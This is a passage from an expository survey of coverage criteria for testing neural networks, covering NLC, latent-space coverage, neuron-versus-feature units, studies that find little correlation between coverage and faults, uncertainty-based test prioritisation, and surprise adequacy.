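By their own assessment, none of twelve earlier criteria meets all eight. Their criterion, *Neural Coverage* (NLC), does, though they designed it around the list. It measures how much each neuron varies over the tests and how much each pair varies together. For a layer l with $m_l$ neurons, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron i and the covariance is taken over the tests:

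$$\text{NLC}=\sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\left|\operatorname{cov}(a_i,a_j)\right|$$

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. In the four-neuron layer from the previous section, inputs A and B give variances of 0.1225, 0.0625, 0 and 0.0025. Adding the absolute covariances between different neurons brings the sum to 0.4225, and dividing by 16 gives about 0.026. Running A a second time would lower this number because the tests would be less spread out. Yuan and colleagues therefore update the score only when a test raises it.

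One experiment compared 10,000 varied test images with noisy copies of just 100 of them to see whether the more diverse set scored higher. The table gives each test set's gain in score over the training data on ResNet.

| Criterion | 10,000 varied images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| k-multisection, 100 bins | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |
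| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Only NLC ranks the varied images first, which is good evidence that repetition inflates it less easily than it does the older criteria. The older criteria are not simply wrong, though, because noise can push neurons to values that no training image produced, and k-multisection coverage registers those values correctly. Whether those values should count depends on what the tester means by diversity.

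NLC also did well at guiding a fuzzer. ResNet misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 altered images that the NLC-guided fuzzer saved, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 from random alteration. However, the guided fuzzer could try up to 50 alterations before saving one, while the random search kept the first one it made.

NLC can miss new combinations of neuron values because it measures spread and joint movement rather than the number of combinations tested. Suppose two tests put a pair of neurons at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both variances and the covariance are 0.25, so NLC is also 0.25. Two more tests at (0, 1) and (1, 0) show the neurons moving independently for the first time, and would raise pairwise coverage from two combinations to all four. But the covariance falls to zero and the formula gives 0.125, so under the update rule these tests do not increase NLC coverage.

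NLC also depends on the scale of activations. Doubling a ReLU layer's weights and biases and halving the weights applied to its output leaves every prediction unchanged, but quadruples that layer's contribution to NLC. NLC scores therefore cannot be compared between networks, even though the criterion has no settings to choose.

Covariance also can't show why two neurons move together. One may drive the other, or an earlier neuron may drive both. *Causality-aware coverage*, which Ren and colleagues consider state of the art along with NLC, tries to estimate which neurons influence which. It scores a test set by the new cause-and-effect relations it reveals. A tester can check such a relation directly by changing one neuron and rerunning the rest of the network. But this takes a separate run for every neuron, and the effect may differ between inputs.

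### Regions that no valid input reaches

Some paths through ordinary code are infeasible. If a program checks `x > 1` and later checks `x < 0` with x unchanged, no input can follow the path where both are true. If a tool includes that path in its total, path coverage can never reach 100%.

Activation space has similar regions, but meaningless inputs can reach some of them. An image of random static may push neurons to values that no photograph would produce. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) argues that tools that alter individual pixels often produce such invalid inputs, which waste testing time and inflate coverage.

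Dola's repair, *Input Distribution Coverage* (IDC), measures coverage in the latent space of a separate network, a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). A VAE has an encoder that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes these numbers towards a bell-curve distribution, so common images lie near the centre and rare ones further out. On handwritten digits, such numbers can track features like slant or stroke thickness. IDC then works as follows:

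1. An out-of-distribution detector discards test images that look too unlike the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining image into a latent vector, and IDC drops the dimensions that carry only noise.
3. IDC cuts each remaining dimension into intervals and discards vectors outside a chosen share of the distribution, such as the central 99%.
4. It counts the combinations of intervals that the tests reach, usually for three dimensions at a time, and divides by the number of feasible combinations.

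With ten useful dimensions and 20 intervals each, there are 120 groups of three dimensions and 8,000 interval combinations per group, or 960,000 in total before IDC removes the infeasible ones. Tests can reach 100% coverage because the remaining combinations are finite and feasible. Dola built a companion tool, CIT4DNN, that reaches full coverage by choosing points in the latent space and decoding them into images.

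The denominator still depends on the VAE, the number of intervals and the cut-off, and the filter can throw out strange but valid images that a tester would particularly want. A more basic limitation is that IDC measures how varied the inputs are without using anything from inside the network under test. Two classifiers that receive the same images get the same score, even if one is broken. A tester still needs another measure to tell whether the inputs led to varied executions.

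### The neuron may be the wrong unit

All the criteria that do look inside treat the neurons as the axes of activation space. That choice can be arbitrary. Take a layer of two neurons with no nonlinear function after it. On some input its activation vector is (1, 0), which covers half the neurons at a threshold of 0.5. Now rotate the layer's output by 45 degrees and adjust the next layer's weights W to undo the rotation:

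$$Wa=(WR^{\top})(Ra),\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0.71&-0.71\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

The activation vector becomes (0.71, 0.71), which covers both neurons. Every prediction stays the same, but coverage rises from 50% to 100%.

NLC has the same weakness. If the layer's output varied only along the first axis, the rotation would double the NLC score. The rotation would not affect TensorFuzz, because rotations preserve the distances between points.

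This argument holds for any vector with only linear operations on either side. The most important case is a transformer's *residual stream*, the vector that the network keeps for each token. Each layer reads from this vector through one matrix of weights and adds its result back through another. If the vector is rotated, these matrices can be adjusted to compensate, apart from some details of how the network rescales the vector. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are therefore poor units of coverage.

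The argument fails for a function such as ReLU, which acts on each number separately. Suppose two neurons' sums are (1, −1) before ReLU, which turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the sums first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No adjustment of the next layer can compensate for this difference. In a transformer, the argument therefore doesn't apply to the neurons of the *MLP blocks*, the parts of each layer that apply such a function to every neuron.

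Even with fixed axes, a single axis may not mean one thing. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called *polysemanticity*. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles. However, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance if features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference.

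### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and used *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction, called a *feature*, is active on few inputs and often has a meaning people can understand. A tester could measure the share of features that the tests activate. This would avoid the arbitrary axes of the residual stream, since the SAE learns its own directions.

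But another SAE may learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the same layer of a language model with different amounts of data and looked for matching features. Only 2% of the features in an SAE trained on 5 million tokens closely matched features in a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did, although that SAE reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did. The paper also cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

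Findings in the same literature partly offset this instability. Different sets of features span similar spaces, and the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that do recur. This is much like the rotation problem, with a stable space and unstable axes. Coverage depends on the axes, so two testers with the same model and the same tests could get different scores and different lists of uncovered features. They could also disagree about the total number of features, since whoever trains the SAE chooses it.

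Testers can't solve this by all using the best SAE, because they can't reliably identify it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar SAE variants three times each. On several standard measures, a different variant ranked first in each round of training. On two measures, SAEs scored worse as training went on.

A direction may also not be a single unit. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. A coverage measure that recorded only whether this direction was active would not distinguish between the four tasks. Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so the result does not show that ordinary features behave this way, only that they need not act as simple on/off switches.

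### The return to neurons

MLP neurons have an advantage here because every tester who opens the same model finds the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that they are also far more readable than researchers had thought. Cammarata revisited an image classifier whose last layer had supplied much of the early evidence for polysemanticity. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

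Cammarata treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many poles that seemed to mix several roles had developed from a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

These estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how weak activations are treated and on what counts as "one thing". Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

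Other work supports parts of the case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

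One of their examples shows why this is more useful for interpreting neurons than for testing. A neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when a prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is easy to describe, but a test about passwords would mark it as covered without testing anything about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so covering any one of them is little evidence that the tests have exercised that fact.

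Counting neurons as units would still require a threshold, but recent work offers a way to base it on the effect of activations, which coverage has lacked. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A tester could reasonably ignore those activations and count a neuron as covered only when its activation is among the remaining 7.8%.

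But that cut-off does not transfer from one model to another. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If each neuron independently had a 21.5% chance of being kept on any token, 20 tokens would cover 99% of them. Real neurons are not independent, so it would take more text, but a coverage score built this way could still get close to its maximum early in testing.

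## Do test suites with higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Coverage measures for neural networks rest on the assumption that tests with higher coverage tend to reveal more errors, as Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. Most studies that tested this assumption directly date from 2019 to 2022 and used image classifiers and steering networks that are small by 2026 standards. They found little or no correlation, although some of them support a weaker conclusion than their authors drew.

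The answer also depends on what counts as a fault. A fault may be a natural error, which is an unaltered image that the network misclassifies, or an adversarial example. Some studies instead measure *robustness*, which is how much an input can be altered before the network's prediction changes.

### Natural errors

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found, according to Xie and colleagues' summary, that existing criteria could not distinguish test sets of the same size that contained different shares of misclassified natural images. Li and colleagues argued that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural images occupy very little of it.

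Aghababaeyan et al. (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, note that several studies found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural images, even where adversarial images produced a positive correlation. So the rise in coverage that Ma and colleagues saw when they added adversarial images in *DeepGauge* is weak evidence that coverage is linked to mistakes on natural images.

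### A hundred networks

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) was the largest of the early studies. Dong, Liu and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, for a total of 100 networks. They compared eight coverage criteria with two kinds of robustness measure. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest alteration that could change a prediction, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly.

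A correlation of −1 means that two measures rank the networks in opposite orders, and +1 means that they rank them in the same order. Neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER score and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation was a weak one between strong neuron activation coverage and the CLEVER score on small colour photographs. Larger gains in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness after retraining either.

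However, the main comparison doesn't show whether tests with higher coverage find more faults, because every network for a given task ran the same standard test images. Coverage varied because the networks varied. Network design also seems to matter a lot, since one family, GoogLeNet, often gave correlations opposite to those of the others.

### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, varied the tests instead. They altered 100 images, spread equally over the classes, with one of two standard attacks. To raise coverage, they added a term to the attack that rewards spreading each layer's activity evenly over its neurons, which makes inactive neurons fire. By changing this term's weight and other settings, they made 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which steer a car.

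They then correlated neuron coverage with three properties of the suites, counting a correlation as strong from 0.7 upwards.

| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the predictions spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

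Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded that higher coverage leads to fewer defects found, less natural images and more biased predictions. The evidence on naturalness is fairly good, because a standard measure of distance from real images rose with coverage on average, under both attacks and at every threshold.

The evidence that higher coverage reduces the number of defects found is weaker. At thresholds above zero, the average correlation between coverage and fooling the network was close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.09. On the ResNet56 network, however, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59. Coverage therefore looks like an unreliable indicator that works on some networks. The average attack success rate did fall as the coverage term was given more weight, from 65% without the term to 35% at the heaviest weight, but a search with two goals will often do worse on each.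 DeepXplore's coverage term also reduced the number of disagreements it found, though to a lesser extent.

A plausible explanation for the claimed bias is that some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search can raise coverage just by making every image look more like one of those classes. In one experiment, researchers took 30 images of each handwritten digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as eights. This isn't the rule, since the average correlation between coverage and how evenly predictions were spread across classes was slightly positive.

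### Retraining on the failures

When tests find a bug in ordinary software, programmers can fix it. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is to retrain it on the images it got wrong. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) tried this with eight image classifiers in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They added adversarial images to the training data in ten batches of 250, choosing those that raised coverage most, and retrained the classifiers after each batch. Coverage kept growing, but no measure of robustness improved steadily.

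They also compared two ways of generating tests. *DeepHunter* is a coverage-guided fuzzer that blurs, rotates and otherwise transforms images. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is an attack that does not use coverage and repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. Each method generated 1,000 images per network. Across the eight networks, PGD's images fooled the network 88.7% to 100% of the time, and DeepHunter's did so 61.7% to 94.4% of the time. DeepHunter did better on only one network.

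Each kind of test improved accuracy mainly on tests of the same kind. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three networks that read house numbers.

| Retrained on | Change on coverage-guided tests | Change on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided tests | +5.1 to +6.9 | 0 to +1.1 |
| PGD attacks | −4.8 to −5.2 | +44.6 to +50.6 |

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated this work with an additional set of satellite images and a larger network. They confirmed that retraining on gradient-based attacks such as PGD does not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests find. The retraining significantly reduced accuracy on those tests.

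Yang and colleagues concluded that DeepHunter and gradient attacks uncover different defects even when they use the same kind of transformation. DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which a gradient attack can't do, so the researchers made a version that could only adjust contrast and brightness, change pixel values and add noise. Retraining on gradient attacks did not repair the defects this version found either.

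That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that coverage guidance caused the result. The type of image change could also explain it, since random noise and a change in brightness are very different from a small, carefully chosen change to every pixel. Separating the two explanations would have required running the same fuzzer without coverage guidance.

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of coverage better in another experiment. They collected two groups of images that the network misclassified, one that raised coverage and one that did not. Networks retrained on the two groups did not differ significantly on any of eleven quality measures. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487 (the usual cut-off is 0.05), so a modest benefit from raising coverage is still possible.

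### Finding people in crowds

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, studied a more practical task, with a network that draws boxes around people in crowded scenes. They altered images from a reserve of 5,000 and counted an altered image as a bug if the detector's precision fell to 60% or less of its original value (30% in a stricter version). In most runs, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original. They then added the bugs to the training data and retrained the detector.

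| Bugs came from | Tested on | Average gain with the coverage rule | Average gain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural alterations | Ordinary images | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural alterations | Adversarial images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial attack | Ordinary images | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial attack | Adversarial images | 63.5% | 67.2% |

The gains are relative to the original detector. Retraining clearly helped, and the coverage rule made almost no difference. The gains were slightly lower with the rule, but this is not good evidence that it does harm, because each average without it comes from only two detectors. In the second row, those two gained 58.3% and 68.6%.

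The experiment also defines coverage loosely, comparing each altered image only with its own original. An image could therefore qualify by activating neurons that earlier tests had already reached. A rule that counted only neurons new to the whole suite might have selected different bugs.

### Why new activations are not the same as errors

Neuron coverage rises when a test produces activations that earlier tests did not, whether or not the network's answer is correct. An unusual photograph of a cat can raise coverage even if the network classifies it correctly, and a misclassified photograph of a typical cat may not raise it at all.

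Yan and colleagues showed that many errors can remain among activations that earlier tests have already covered. They restricted a gradient attack so that its images would change coverage as little as possible, and it still fooled the networks almost every time. They also found that the number of top-k neuron patterns grew at nearly the same rate whether they added adversarial images or the unaltered originals.

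In ordinary code, a test must run a faulty line to reveal the fault. Covering a neuron doesn't play the same role, because the same neurons take part in right and wrong answers, and an error usually comes from their combined values. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image containing both gives full coverage, but it doesn't test a vehicle alone, a stop sign alone, or an empty road.

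Li and colleagues argue that coverage-guided tools found faults because they were searching for errors directly, as DeepXplore does when it looks for disagreements. To show that coverage helps, researchers have to run the same search with and without it. Researchers made similar comparisons in the DeepXplore paper, in Harel-Canada and colleagues' work with generated suites, and in the person-detection study, and none of the three showed a clear gain in faults from coverage.

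TensorFuzz is an exception. It beat random search, possibly because neither method could follow a gradient towards the fault. Without a way to measure progress towards an error, a search may benefit from trying something new, as an ordinary fuzzer does. If so, coverage would be most useful where direct attacks are unavailable, but the faults in that experiment were too artificial to settle this.

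### Better criteria and the case for diversity

Neuron coverage is the crudest criterion, so other criteria may work better. *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven criteria on natural images, using six datasets and nine networks. Criteria based on relationships between neurons tracked the diversity of a test set better than criteria that treat each neuron separately. The critical-path criteria of Xie and colleagues correlated highly with diversity.

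Other criteria could help identify natural images that the network would misclassify: strong activation coverage, boundary coverage and *surprise adequacy*, a family of scores for how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. These criteria detect activations that are unusual compared with training, which is closer to anomaly detection than to measuring how much of a network the tests have reached. Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of settings strongly affected the results.

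Diversity may be worth having even if it doesn't predict faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different things, so the missing correlation between them is not a defect of coverage. For example, a suite of only adversarial images would reveal many faults but leave most ordinary situations untested.

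This is a fair point, but it leaves coverage with a more limited use, for which other measures may work better. Aghababaeyan et al. found that the diversity of image features guided testing more reliably than coverage did. A tester can measure this diversity without looking inside the network under test.

Kim and colleagues also find problems with Neural Coverage (NLC), the layer-wise criterion of Yuan and colleagues. NLC updates only when a test raises the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. Suppose four tests give a neuron the values 10, −10, 5 and −5. If 10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100, and NLC leaves out the other two tests because they would lower it. If 5 and −5 come first, the variance starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 once all four tests are included. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. A single layer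 could also dominate the total and obscure what happened in the rest of the network.

Kim and colleagues suggest replacing NLC's sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the activations spread. This would distinguish between correlation patterns that receive the same NLC score, though they accept that it would not solve the other problems. It would also add a new problem, because the determinant is zero if any neuron in the layer never varies or if the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons.

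Kim and colleagues' objection to how researchers evaluate new criteria matters more here. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion should score a set of adversarial images higher than the ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues see no reason to expect this, since a set of edge cases can cover less than a broad set of ordinary images. If they are right, a criterion can score adversarial images higher without being any better at predicting ordinary errors.

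Research has continued despite these criticisms. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues describe coverage-guided testing as a central approach that researchers have increasingly adopted.

### The same dispute about ordinary code

Harel-Canada and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one from ordinary software testing. In *Coverage is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness once they held the number of tests fixed.

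Suite size alone can create a correlation between coverage and faults found. If each test has a 5% chance of exposing a fault, a suite of 100 tests will expose a fault about 5 times, and a suite of 1,000 about 50 times. The larger suite will almost certainly have higher coverage too, so coverage will appear to predict faults even if it adds no information beyond the number of tests.

Yan and colleagues, writing for the same 2020 conference as Harel-Canada and colleagues, took the opposite view of ordinary code, saying that many earlier studies had established that higher coverage goes with better software. The two positions can be reconciled by considering whether the size of the test suite is fixed. A programmer deciding whether to test code that has never run would be adding tests to the suite, and those tests may well find bugs. Someone choosing between two suites of 500 tests has much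 less reason to rely on coverage.

The dispute makes the results for neural networks less surprising, but it isn't a reason to trust neuron coverage. Li and colleagues compared test sets of equal size, and every suite that Harel-Canada and colleagues made had 100 images, so both sets of results are comparable with those of Inozemtseva and Holmes. Ordinary code coverage still has the advantage that an unexecuted line is definitely untested, while it is often unclear what an inactive neuron leaves untested.

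### Choosing which images to label

Testers often have far more images than they can afford to label, and would like to label the ones that the network got wrong first. The simplest way to guess which those are is to look at how uncertain the network's output is. *DeepGini* does this with a score based on the probability $p_i$ that the network gives to each class i:

$$\text{Gini}(x)=1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

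If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is about 0.04. If it gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 0.58, so the tester should label that image sooner.

Coverage can also rank images, for instance by always choosing the one that would add the most new neurons. But at a low threshold, a few dozen images can cover nearly all of a classifier's neurons, and the order of the rest is then close to arbitrary. In *DeepGini*'s experiments, the uncertainty score found misclassified images more effectively than coverage-based rankings did, and with less computation. Retraining on the images it ranked highest also improved the networks more.

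Ranking inputs by uncertainty puts confident mistakes last. One of the attacks that Harel-Canada and colleagues used has a setting that makes a network more confident in its wrong answer. The ranking can also fill the front of the queue with near-duplicates, such as hundreds of digits that could be either a 4 or a 9, and it doesn't show which kinds of image are missing from the collection.

The boundary criteria that did well in the study by Wang and colleagues might catch some confident mistakes, since they depend on unusual activations inside the network and not on the final probabilities. Researchers would need to test them on errors that the network made with high confidence, because good average performance could come entirely from errors that the uncertainty score would also have found.

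## How can the strangeness of a single execution be measured?

Coverage scores a whole set of tests and gives little information about any one of them. Boundary coverage, for example, records that an image pushed a neuron beyond its training range, but counts a value just over the limit the same as one a hundred times larger. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed giving each run its own score, called *surprise adequacy*. They record the run's *activation trace*, the vector of activations that a layer or the whole network produces on one input, and measure how far it lies from the traces of the training data.

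For a classifier, they compare a run only with training inputs that the network puts in the same class. If the network classifies a fox as a cat, the fox's trace might look ordinary among all the training traces but odd among the traces of cats.

### Three versions of the score

*Likelihood-based surprise adequacy* (LSA) measures how crowded the training traces are around the new one. It uses *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve on every training trace and averages the curves. The score is the negative logarithm of the resulting density:

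$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i\in T}K_H\big(\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_i)\big),\qquad \text{LSA}(x)=-\log \hat f(x)$$

Here T is the set of training inputs in the same class, α(x) is the activation trace of x, and K is a bell curve whose width depends on H. For example, suppose a single neuron has training activations of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.2. A new run with an activation of 0.2 has a density of 1.47 and a score of −0.39, while a run with an activation of 1.0 has a density of 0.0076 and a score of 4.88.

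*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) prints the definition of LSA as the density itself, without the logarithm and minus sign. Code that followed this formula literally would rank the most ordinary runs as the most surprising.

*Distance-based surprise adequacy* (DSA) compares two distances. The first runs from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class, $x_a$. The second runs from $x_a$ to the nearest training trace of any other class, $x_b$:

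$$\text{DSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert\alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\rVert}$$

Suppose a run has the trace (1, 0), its nearest same-class training trace is (0, 0), and the other-class trace nearest to (0, 0) is (0, 2). The distances are 1 and 2, and the score is their ratio, 1/2. A run at (3, 0) with the same neighbours scores 3/2, because it lies further from its nearest same-class trace than that trace lies from the nearest trace of another class.

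Ma, Papadakis and colleagues also print this formula differently, measuring the second distance from the new run instead of from $x_a$. The two runs then score 0.45 and 0.83. The difference matters most for very strange runs. With the same neighbours, a run at (300, 0) scores 150 in the original version but just under 1 in the altered one, because it is about 300 away from both neighbours. The altered score still rises near the boundary between two classes, but it is nearly the same for a run near the boundary as for one that is far from everything.

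DSA needs classes, so it does not suit a network that outputs a steering angle. Both DSA and LSA also compare every new run with a large number of stored traces. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, avoided this with a third version based on *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance from a mean, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction:

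$$\text{MDSA}(x)=\sqrt{(\alpha(x)-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(\alpha(x)-\mu)}$$

The mean μ and covariance matrix S summarise the training traces of one class, and a tester calculates them only once. Suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the two neurons vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Runs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the mean, but their scores are 1 and 10.

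A single mean is a crude summary, though. If a class contains two clusters, such as sevens with and without a crossbar, a run halfway between them can land on the mean and score zero, even if no training trace lies nearby. LSA with narrow bell curves would give that run a high score.

Kim, Feldt and colleagues developed this version for a Hyundai network that labels every pixel of a road scene. They estimated from public prices that labelling one second of video by hand would cost roughly $300 to $600. They could use surprise to predict which images the network would handle well, and leaving those images unlabelled saved up to half the labelling cost with a negligible loss of accuracy in the evaluation.

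### Surprising, but not absurdly so

Kim, Feldt and Yoo argue that a good test should be surprising, but not excessively so. A very familiar image is unlikely to reveal a fault, while a picture of a traffic sign is irrelevant to a classifier of animal photographs, however surprising it is. A good test set should therefore contain a range of scores. *Surprise coverage* measures this by dividing the scores between zero and an upper bound U into n bins and counting the bins that the tests reach:

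$$\text{SC}(X)=\frac{\left|\{b_i:\ \exists x\in X,\ \text{score}(x)\in b_i\}\right|}{n}$$

With U = 2 and four bins, the runs that scored 1/2 and 3/2 fall in the first and third bins, so coverage is 50%. The run that scored 150 falls outside the range and does not add to coverage.

Tests that score above the upper bound count as absurd, and the researchers chose this bound by hand. For LSA they set it to 2,000 for a digit classifier, 100 for a classifier of small photographs, and 5 for one of two steering networks. Surprise coverage therefore has the same denominator problem as k-multisection coverage, and a tester cannot compare its percentages between networks.

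### The original experiments

The 2018 experiments used those four networks, including both steering networks. The classifiers' accuracy fell as the researchers gradually added more surprising images to a test set that began with the least surprising ones. Altered road scenes with higher LSA scores tended to be harder for a person to recognise.

They then used the scores to separate ordinary test images from adversarial examples made with five attacks. They measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal case above a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With DSA over all neurons, AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on digits and 0.72 to 0.93 on small photographs.

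The choice of layer made a large difference. On digits, LSA at the first layer scored at least 0.98 against every attack, but at the last hidden layer it scored 0.38 against one of them, which is worse than guessing. That attack produced images whose traces were less surprising than those of the originals. On photographs, LSA at one deep layer scored 0.998 against one version of an attack and 0.52 against another version. A tester who doesn't know the attack in advance has no reliable way to pick the best layer.

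Surprise coverage rose along with most of the older criteria as the researchers added adversarial images. On digits, the distance-based version rose from 46.0% to 72.3%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. Like the comparison in *DeepGauge*, this one can't separate the effect of the kind of image from the effect of the number of images, because the final set was 50% larger than the first.

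The last experiment tested whether surprise could guide retraining. The researchers drew 100 adversarial or synthetic images at random from the lowest quarter of the range of surprise scores, the lower half, the lower three quarters, or the full range. They retrained the network on each sample and repeated this 20 times. Sampling from the full range gave the best results in 13 of 23 comparisons.

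The paper's headline figure, an improvement in accuracy of up to 77.5%, is relative. Against one attack on digits, accuracy was 15.6% after retraining on the lowest quarter and 27.7% after retraining on the full range. When LSA was used instead of DSA, retraining on the full range gave the worst result against the same attack. Drawing from the full range is also almost the same as picking adversarial images at random. The results therefore suggest that leaving out surprising images makes retraining less effective, but they don't show that choosing images by surprise works better than choosing them at random.

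### The re-examination and the cost

*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) repeated the detection experiment on digits with a different network, trained 100 times from scratch. It used one adversarial attack and added realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast.

| Altered images | Mean AUROC, DSA | Mean AUROC, LSA | Range of LSA over 100 networks |
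|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Corrupted | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76–0.80 |

This supports the original finding that both scores detect altered digits, although they detect realistic changes less well than attacks. The last column shows that networks with the same design and training data gave noticeably different results, a problem the original study missed. A score from one trained network may therefore not be typical. The team did not repeat the retraining experiment.

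Their other concern was the amount of computation DSA requires. It compares each new trace with every training trace, so the number of distances is the number of tests times the number of training inputs. For the MNIST digit images, with 10,000 tests and 60,000 training inputs, that is 600 million distances.

Weiss and colleagues rewrote the code to process many distances at once and use several processor cores. On a desktop computer, the time for 10,000 digits fell from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds. LSA took 60% less time on a laptop but no less on the desktop. Kim, Feldt and Yoo now direct users of their code to the faster version.

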